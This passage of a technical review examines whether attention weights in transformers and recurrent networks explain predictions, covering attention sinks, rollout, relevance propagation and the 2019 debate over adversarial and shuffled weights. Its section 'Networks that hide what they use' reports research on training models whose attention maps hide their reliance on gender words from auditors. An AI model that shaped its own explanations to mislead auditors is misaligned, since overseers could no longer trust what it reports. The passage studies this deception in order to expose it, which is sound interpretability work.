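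Designers choose by trial whether a model predicts from an average across positions or from a single summary position. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, tested both on transformers that read a cell's gene activity as a sequence and identify the type of cell. In early and middle layers, averaging was generally more accurate because information about the cell type was spread over many positions. By the last layer, that information was more concentrated in the summary position. There, the summary position was more accurate in all six combinations of model and task for the scGPT family, and in 11 of 15 for the Cell2Sentence family, with averaging more accurate in the other four. Anyone reading an attention map therefore needs to know how the model forms its prediction.

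### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws heavy weight whatever the text is about. It is usually the first token, and researchers have proposed two main causes.

One explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head distribute its full weight even when nothing in the sequence is useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes this explanation as widely discussed. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds that the surplus weight goes to the first token because that token's value vector is close to zero.

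*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model must form a sink to solve one particular task, in which it has to combine information from the context when it meets a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. If ReLU replaces softmax, the sink is unnecessary because the head can give every position a weight of zero. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed sum.

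The other proposed cause is the special place of the first token under a causal mask. It can attend only to itself, so attention never brings it anything from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Later tokens average several value vectors, and averaging reduces variance: the equal-weight average of four independent vectors has a quarter of the variance of one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) follows the consequences through the network:

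1. The first token keeps its high variance while that of later tokens falls.
2. This outlier activates a few "super neurons" in the feed-forward network, which produce extremely large values in a few components of the first token's vector.
3. Skip connections and normalization carry the distortion into later layers, where it dominates the dot products between queries and keys. The softmax then gives the first token a large weight.

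Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight independently, greatly reduced the sinks during training. That result fits both explanations. The role of the extreme values is less certain, because *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* cites another 2026 study in which changing the normalization suppressed the extreme values but the sinks persisted. The sum-to-one constraint is better supported, although it alone doesn't determine which token becomes the sink.

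On either account, a sink receives its weight because of its position and because the head has nothing more useful to compute. The weight does not measure how relevant the token is to the case, even though removing the sink can damage the model. In a loan process, the first event is typically *Submit application*. If every application starts with this event, it cannot explain why the model predicts an offer for one applicant and a rejection for another, however high its attention weight.

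Most research on sinks concerns large language models, and a small process model may not have any. An analyst can check by averaging the weight on each position over many different traces. If the first position receives heavy weight regardless of what happened later, its weight in a single case can mostly be ignored.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace the attention weights of a deep network back to the original inputs. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it along with a related method, attention flow. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much information from an input reaches the last layer, it multiplies the proportions along each path and adds the products.

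For each layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $W_l$. They then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection, and multiply the layers together:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde A_1 = A_1$$

In the two-layer loan example, halving the weights and adding 0.5 to each event's weight on itself gives these rows for layer 1:

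- *Check credit*: (1, 0, 0)
- *Receive documents*: (0.4, 0.6, 0)
- *Review file*: (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)

The *Review file* row of layer 2 becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Its rollout is the sum of the three layer-1 rows, weighted by these numbers:

$$0.05\,(1,0,0) + 0.4\,(0.4,0.6,0) + 0.55\,(0.1,0.1,0.8) = (0.265,\ 0.295,\ 0.44)$$

The next table compares this with the raw weights and with a product that leaves out the skip connections.

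| Calculation for Review file | Check credit | Receive documents | Review file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product of both layers, no skip connections | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Attention rollout | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.44 |

Each calculation puts a different event first. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the skip connection and the attention step contribute equally, which Abnar and Zuidema adopted for simplicity. In a real network, the proportions depend on the lengths and directions of the vectors, which rollout doesn't use. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of exactly how the network's internal vectors change.

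A causal mask also biases rollout toward earlier events. Suppose every event spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier events, in both layers. Rollout for *Review file* then gives *Check credit* 0.32 and *Receive documents* 0.24, although every event that can attend to both weights them equally. *Check credit* scores higher because it comes earlier, so more paths lead to it. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask and warned that models with one would need a correction for this bias.

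"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests rollout, which traces attention back through the layers to the input words, on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In 2,000 sentences, each word in turn was replaced with an "unknown" symbol and the effect on the predicted probability was recorded. In the last layer, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. The raw weights of the first layer did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69. This is expected if the main problem is that later layers mix information from different words, since first-layer weights still refer to single words.

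Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from the last layer to each input. On the verb task, its correlation reached 0.70 in the last layer, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the sequence length, while rollout's grows with the square. Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients on a sentiment task, where all three correlated weakly in the last layer, at 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlation on the verb task may be higher partly because one word, the subject, usually decides the answer.

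Even an accurate rollout would not explain a particular prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates contributions to the summary position regardless of which class scores highest. For the loan model, the map would be the same whether the manager asked about *Make offer* or *Reject*. Like the raw weights, the map can't show that an event counted against an offer.

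### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one chosen output, such as *Make offer*, and works backwards. At each step, it divides the score of a unit among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and learned weights $w_{ij}$, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

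In practice, the denominator includes a tiny term to avoid division by zero. If *Receive documents* contributes +5 to a score of 4 and *Check credit* contributes −1, their relevances are +5 and −1. These add up to the score, a property called conservation. In a purely linear network, each relevance equals the drop in the score when that input is removed.

A transformer is not linear, so LRP needs extra rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rules. Skip connections need no special treatment because they are additions. In the feed-forward network, relevance passes through the linear parts by the formula above and through the activation function unchanged. For normalization, LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant.

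The variants differ mainly in how they treat the product of an attention weight and a value vector. CP-LRP, from 2022, holds the weights fixed and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half the relevance to the weights and passes that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An event with a short value vector, like the credit check with a weight of 0.70 in the previous section, can then receive relevance for drawing weight away from other events. However, AttnLRP's softmax step is an approximation and doesn't exactly conserve the total relevance.

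LRP therefore accounts for signs, value vectors, feed-forward networks and a specific output, which rollout does not. Choosing a specific output makes a visible difference in image models. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a picture of two dogs in which rollout highlights both, while a relevance method highlights only the dog in the predicted class.

But the result depends on the rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP's rule splits relevance equally between two factors. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the three numbers receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24. The paper also describes two networks built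 to compute the same function in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP also don't pass relevance back to the positional encodings, the part of an embedding that records an item's position. This could matter a great deal for a loan model that relies on the credit check coming second.

### Rollout and relevance propagation in recent tests

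Two studies, one by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and one by You and colleagues, compared rollout with the two variants of LRP. They removed or altered inputs, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and tracked the model's score. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the resulting measure, and higher values are better. Its scale differs from model to model, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

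| Model and data | Rollout | LRP with fixed attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M), cells | 0.017 | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B), cells | −0.002 | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT, blood cells | 0.885 | 4.948 | 5.140 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| BERT, long film reviews | 1.47 | 6.75 | 6.36 |

LRP did better in every row. Random rankings scored 0.013 and 0.005 on the two Cell2Sentence models, so rollout was no better than chance there. These models have a causal mask, whereas scGPT, where rollout did better than chance, is an encoder. The bias towards early tokens that Abnar and Zuidema warned about may explain part of the difference, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test this.

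You and colleagues also masked the words of the reviews one at a time and compared the effects with the methods' scores. On the short reviews, the correlation was 0.08 for rollout, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the long ones, it was 0.04, 0.25 and 0.26. Even CP-LRP's scores agreed only moderately with the effect of removing single words, and neither variant of LRP was best on every measure.

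These figures for rollout are in some doubt because You and colleagues print its formula without the identity matrix and say that it ignores skip connections, a claim that Mondal and Jagtap repeat for image models. Abnar and Zuidema's method does include them, though crudely. If You and colleagues ran the formula as printed, they tested a version closer to the middle row of the loan table. Their low correlation on short reviews is still consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's own result on sentiment.

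Which relevance method works best also depends on the model. Arras and colleagues had language models choose between a singular and a plural verb, then checked whether each method ranked the subject of the sentence among the top two tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AttnLRP did so in 88% of cases and ALTI-Logit, a method that follows the skip connections, in 69%. For the small GPT-2 model, ALTI-Logit did better, with 87% against 71% for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Their test assumes that a model that gets the verb right used the subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

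Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes an importance map also state the rules used to produce it. For LRP, that means at least naming the variant and the output it started from.

### What remains in a one-layer model

The transformer that Käppel and colleagues examined has a single layer, which avoids the problem of mixed inputs. Its heads compute value vectors directly from the embeddings, so a weight on *Check credit* refers only to that event and its position. Rollout only halves the weights and adds 0.5 to each event's weight on itself, which leaves the order of the other events unchanged.

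The routes around attention remain. The skip connection carries each event's embedding past the heads, and the feed-forward network can still change or combine what they collected. If the model uses mean pooling, the last event's row is also the wrong one to read on its own. Averaging the outputs $o_i$ of one head over $n$ positions gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i o_i = \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\Big) v_j$$

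so the value vector of event $j$ enters with the average of its column. If *Review file* gives *Check credit* a weight of 0.70 but the other two events in the prefix give it 0.10 each, its average weight is 0.30. Even this is exact only before the feed-forward network, which processes each position before the pooling.

Sinks can also form in a one-layer model, because its weights must still sum to 1. The process that *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* describes can't cause them, since the extreme values arise in the feed-forward network and there is no later attention layer for them to affect. But a head with no useful information to collect could still learn to put its weight on the first event or on padding.

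## Experiments that replace the attention weights

If a prediction depends on the attention weights, changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 on many texts, including the film review in which they moved the weight from "waste" to "was". They used recurrent networks rather than transformers. The dispute that followed was partly about those networks and partly about what counts as an explanation.

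### Attention weights and other measures of importance

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, updating a summary of what it has read so far. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, so the vector it produces for each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer multiplies each vector by a weight and adds up the results, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. The network has no skip connection, so the text affects the prediction only through this weighted sum.

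They trained such networks on twelve datasets: seven for text classification, four for question answering, and one for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained an averaging encoder, a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each of its vectors contains information about only one word.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the total variation distance (TVD) between the predictions with and without the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about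 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The table shows the average correlations for eight of the datasets. A range means that the average differed between classes.

| Dataset | Weights and gradients, BiLSTM | Weights and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Weights and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
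| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

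The attention weights agreed much better with the gradients when each vector represented a single word. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement, because it mixes information from many words into each vector, while the attention map labels that vector with only one word.

In this test, the arbitrary ranking of the many unimportant words in a long text could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the weights, except on SNLI. Noise from unimportant words should have lowered that agreement too. Jain and Wallace left open whether the few most important words might still get the highest weights.

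More fundamentally, neither comparison measure is known to be right. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that in 2021 Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of importance measures and therefore rejected agreement as a test. Disagreement between two measures shows only that at least one is a poor guide to what the other measures. Changing the attention weights avoids this problem because it needs no second measure of importance.

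### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, kept the rest of the network fixed, and took the median change in the prediction. In many texts, this change was small even though one word had started with a large weight. For the film review with "waste", it was 0.006.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For one alternative set $\tilde\alpha$, the search amounts to

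$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\hat y(\alpha)$ is the prediction with weights $\alpha$. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts the search found a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) close to its maximum of 0.69. Texts in which one word had a very large weight were only slightly harder to change in this way.

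The structure of the network helps to explain these results. In a classifier with two classes, the output layer in effect reduces each word's vector $h_t$ to a single number $s_t$, which is positive if the vector favours one class and negative if it favours the other. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two such networks read a four-event loan application, predict the probability of an offer and compute the same attention weights:

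| Event | Attention weight | $s_t$ in network A | $s_t$ in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit application | 0.1 | 1.9 | −1 |
| Check credit | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Receive documents | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1 |
| Review file | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1 |

Networks A and B have identical attention maps, but swapping the attention weights of *Submit application* and *Check credit* distinguishes them. The swap lowers network A's predicted probability of an offer only from 0.89 to 0.87, but network B's from 0.92 to 0.38. Network A has spread the evidence for an offer over all four positions before the attention layer, so its prediction hardly depends on which positions get the most weight.

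Even when the $s_t$ differ, the null space is larger here than in a single head, because only one number has to stay the same instead of a whole output vector. For a film review of average length (179 words), the weights can change in at least 177 dimensions without affecting the prediction.

The hospital notes were an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace guess that a few words in the notes indicate diabetes almost by themselves, which would make this case resemble network B. For patients without diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction.

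Some of the alternative weights are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than their JSD suggests. In one question-answering example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights favour the second "garden" and the adversarial weights favour the first. The answer is the same word either way, so a change of only 0.003 in the output is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace also conceded that a prediction may have several valid explanations and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

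### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

That last concession is central to Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. During training, the part of the network that computes the weights and the parts that use them adapt to each other. Jain and Wallace bypassed the part that computes the weights and chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not found a network that makes the same predictions and produces the alternative weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first. In addition, nobody had measured how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs, so it was unclear how unusual the adversarial weights were.

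These are good objections to treating adversarial weights as an equally good explanation, but they give less support to the claim that the original weights mattered. Any test of whether a prediction depends on the weights has to change something that the network would have left alone. If the prediction changes, the output layer may simply have reacted to an unfamiliar input. A prediction that stays the same after 100 shuffles is harder to dismiss as evidence that it did not depend on the original weights.

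Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on six of the classification datasets, again with BiLSTMs.

### Does the network need attention?

In the first test, they trained the same network with all attention weights fixed at equal values. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct (1 is perfect).

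| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the two news datasets, the network did almost as well without learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from their later tests because attention can't explain much when learning the weights makes so little difference. They kept SST as a borderline case. 20 Newsgroups had also produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table, so some of the most striking evidence against attention as an explanation came from a task that barely required learned weights.

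Results on other hospital data suggest that this objection has limits. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted events such as readmission, death within a year and complications after surgery. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding attention to a recurrent network raised this score from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death. But the correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.24 to 0.49.

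Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights at prediction time with weights calculated from a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word the same importance in every context. The score for readmission fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, and the score for knee surgery complications rose from 0.79 to 0.81. In a task with 25 diagnoses, the score fell further, from 0.86 to 0.81. The new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, so a network that needs attention does not always need the particular weights it learned.

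But this comparison was with a network that had no attention layer, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the layer and made its weights equal. Notes in these datasets average about 2,600 to 3,900 words, and a network without attention may carry information poorly across texts that long. Part of the gain may come from giving every word a short path to the output.

### Random seeds and borrowed weights

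For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting values. The attention weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for patients whose notes did not identify them as diabetic. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the adversarial results for this group were less impressive than they had looked. The variation also counts against the maps, because a hospital that retrained its network could get quite different explanations for the same patients without anyone having searched for them.

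The third test asked whether weights from a trained BiLSTM are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word separately, and gave it fixed weights from various sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
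| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network got better results with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Arbitrary weights would not have helped, so the BiLSTM must have learned something about which words matter for the task.

This is evidence about the task more than about any one prediction. If the weight on "waste" is large, the table suggests that "waste" is a useful word for judging reviews. But the BiLSTM may have made its prediction from vectors in which information about "waste" had spread to the neighbouring words. The simple network has no such vectors, so it has to use the word itself.

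### A network trained to have different weights

The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own main objection. They trained a second network, the adversary, to copy the predictions of the original while computing different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathcal L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

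where $a$ stands for the adversary, $b$ for the original network and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term penalizes different predictions, the second rewards different weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike the weights from Jain and Wallace's search, the adversary's weights come from one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

With $\lambda$ at zero, the second network only had to copy the predictions, and its weights were close to the original ones (an average JSD of 0.04 on IMDb and 0.10 on Diabetes). With larger values of $\lambda$, the weights differed more. On IMDb the second network reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original network's 0.902. Its predictions differed from the original ones by an average TVD of only 0.022.

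The adversary could use very different weights on film reviews with almost no loss in performance, but not on Diabetes. There it kept the original F1 score of 0.775 up to a JSD of about 0.41. At a JSD of 0.646, its score had fallen to 0.690, below the 0.706 that the network reached with equal weights.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter used the adversary's weights in the simple network, the results on SST and IMDb were much worse than with equal weights. They concluded that the adversary's weights had lost something that ordinary training learns. But the adversary itself still classified film reviews well. Its vectors presumably carried the relevant information to positions where the weights could collect it, and the simple network has no way of doing this. A map of the adversary's weights would mislead anyone who took each weight to show the importance of the word at its position, even though the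 network computed and used those weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. They also accepted that adversarial weights exist for recurrent networks in some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. But they maintained that Jain and Wallace, by searching for adversarial weights separately for each text, had greatly exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

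### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. The tasks were sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicting the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

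Some of Serrano and Smith's networks followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, which gives weights first to words and then to whole sentences. In these networks, they removed either the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. In about 8% to 12% of documents, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class but removing the random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. Part of the reason is that documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

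The next experiment removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. If the weights rank importance well, removing the items with the largest weights first should change the class quickly. This order was usually faster than a random one, but often much slower than removing items in order of their gradients. In each of the 16 networks whose encoder mixes neighbouring items, the gradient order was faster for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. The gradient had an advantage because it measured how the decision responds to a change in an attention weight, and the test changed those weights.

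In networks that gave weights directly to words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the text before the class changed, so the few highlighted words were not enough to account for the decision. This happened mostly with recurrent encoders. The class changed much sooner when the encoder could combine each word with only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights also ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder.

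### Networks that hide what they use

All these networks except Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary were trained in the ordinary way, which does not reward misleading attention weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can train a network whose attention weights on chosen words are close to zero even though its predictions still depend on those words.

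One of their tasks was to decide from a short biography whether someone is a physician or a surgeon. They arranged the data so that gender was a strong clue. In another, the label was the person's gender, so the pronouns revealed the answer. The next table shows their results for BERT. The weights are averaged over the heads and are those of the summary token, which BERT uses to make its prediction.

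| Task | Accuracy without the gender words | Ordinary network: accuracy, weight on gender words | Altered network: accuracy, weight on gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of the person | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |

The second row is the stronger evidence. BERT reached only 72.8% without the pronouns, so an altered network with 99.9% accuracy must still be using them. Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked attention between the gender words and the other words in every layer, so that information about gender could not reach the summary token through neighbouring words. Their results were similar for the head with the largest weight on the gender words instead of the average.

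They traced how the information got through in simpler networks. A BiLSTM passed it from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer, and still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases after they set the attention weights on the pronouns to zero. A network without an encoder could not pass information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors much longer instead. A very long vector can still contribute a lot to the weighted sum when its weight is tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues found the reverse in BERT, where short vectors received large weights.

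The networks did not always stay accurate when they put little attention weight on the words they needed. When the task was to judge a film review with an irrelevant sentence added, BERT kept its accuracy of about 90% with almost no weight on the review, but the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 77% to about 61%.

The experiment shows that an attention map that puts little weight on the words a task requires is poor evidence that the model ignores them, especially if whoever built the model has an interest in the result of an audit. It does not show that ordinary attention maps usually miss such words, since most of the weight in the ordinary networks often fell on them. In the gender task, the pronouns received 99% of the weight in the network without an encoder and 97% in the BiLSTM.

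Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of three versions of the BiLSTM. They thought that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions, but 0% of those made by the altered network or by an adversary built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. All three networks used gender and had about the same accuracy. The study had only three participants, though they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

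### From recurrent networks to transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention or self-attention might behave differently, and the numbers from the 2019 experiments do not transfer directly to transformers. Information from different tokens becomes more mixed with each transformer layer, so a late layer resembles the BiLSTM, while the first layer is closer to the averaging encoder, where weights and gradients agreed much better. Abnar and Zuidema's results on verbs fit this pattern, since raw weights were far more informative in the first layer than in the last.

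Mixing is less of a problem in a one-layer transformer for business processes, but the skip connection makes an unchanged prediction harder to interpret. Information about the event may have bypassed the changed weights through the skip connection or another head, which was impossible in Jain and Wallace's network. An unchanged prediction therefore shows that the model did not need those weights, but not that it ignored the event.

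Replacing weights is also less straightforward in a deep transformer. If a researcher changes the weights in the second layer, the third layer receives different vectors and computes different weights. To change only the second layer's weights, the researcher would have to freeze the weights in later layers, which tests something different. Jain and Wallace's network had only one attention layer, so they did not face this choice.

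Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about unnecessary attention also applies differently to transformers. A BiLSTM can combine information from different words before its attention layer, so it may do well with equal attention weights. In a transformer, attention is normally the only step that moves information between positions, so the model is much less likely to work without any attention, though it may still work without a particular head. The results of Pruthi and colleagues apply most directly, because one of the networks they altered was a transformer.

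### Shifting attention in language models

Recent tests on larger language models support the sceptics in part. In Cunningham and Cirone's removal tests, for example, attention weights were generally the worst way of ranking words. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya moved the attention instead. They started from the observation that average attention weights fall steeply with distance, and wanted to know whether this decline limits how well a model uses earlier text. In GPT-2, a token 50 positions back gets about 90% less weight than one 5 positions back.

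They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help to carry context forward, so they increased the attention to these tokens. They added a constant $\delta$ to each such token's scaled dot product before the softmax, in every head and layer. A $\delta$ of 2, the largest they tried, multiplies the token's exponential by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. They report that, at a distance of 5 tokens, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

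The models' performance did not improve accordingly:

| Model | Effect of shifting attention | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant effect | 10 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant effect | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points | 2 |
| OPT-1.3B | Better at 10 to 30 tokens, slightly worse at 40 to 90 | 5 |

For OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But inserting a new comma at a likely clause boundary damaged later predictions less than inserting a random word. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens help because of the information the network computes at their positions, rather than how much attention they receive. However, the random words and commas went into different places, so position may account for part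 of the difference.

Dangal and Shakya also hid a name in a text among three distractors and checked whether the model ranked the right name first of the four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. OPT's attention declines more slowly with distance, so in this comparison alone a slower decline goes with better retrieval. Dangal and Shakya cite the result as evidence that the decline does not predict retrieval. They argue that LLaMA's steeper curve is the "opposite" of what the decline would predict, but their table of attention weights contradicts this. GPT-2 and its smaller version scored below chance, so their results are uninformative, and the two remaining models are too few to settle whether the decline predicts retrieval.

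The attention shift is better evidence, but it also has gaps. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift only at a distance of 5 tokens, although they tested its effects at distances of up to 90. The starting value they give for OPT-1.3B (0.0113) is the same as the average their appendix lists for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated the tokens they meant to boost. They report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", but their only formula for degradation concerns attention weights, so the size of the effects is hard to interpret.

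Even taken at face value, the result comes from a crude change. Dangal and Shakya boosted a whole class of tokens in every head at once, which could help some heads and disturb others. The result is evidence against using average attention to measure which tokens a model relies on, but it does not show that the weight a particular head gives a particular word is irrelevant to a prediction.

### What depends on the meaning of "explanation"

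Jain and Wallace and their critics both accept that attention weights in recurrent networks often disagree with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights can sometimes leave predictions almost unchanged. Neither side claims that the weights are arbitrary in every task, and both single out the diabetes task as one where changing the weights affects the predictions. Chaszczewicz adds that this early debate rested on a narrow range of tasks and cites a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues that found attention more explanatory in other tasks.

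The remaining disagreement is about how much an explanation has to establish. For Jain and Wallace, it has to identify which inputs are responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, under this definition, it is a problem that many different sets of weights can give the same prediction. They also mention a weaker sense of explanation, in which the weights make a model partly transparent because the model uses them in its computation. No experiment in this debate contradicts the weaker claim, but that claim establishes only that the model attended to a word.

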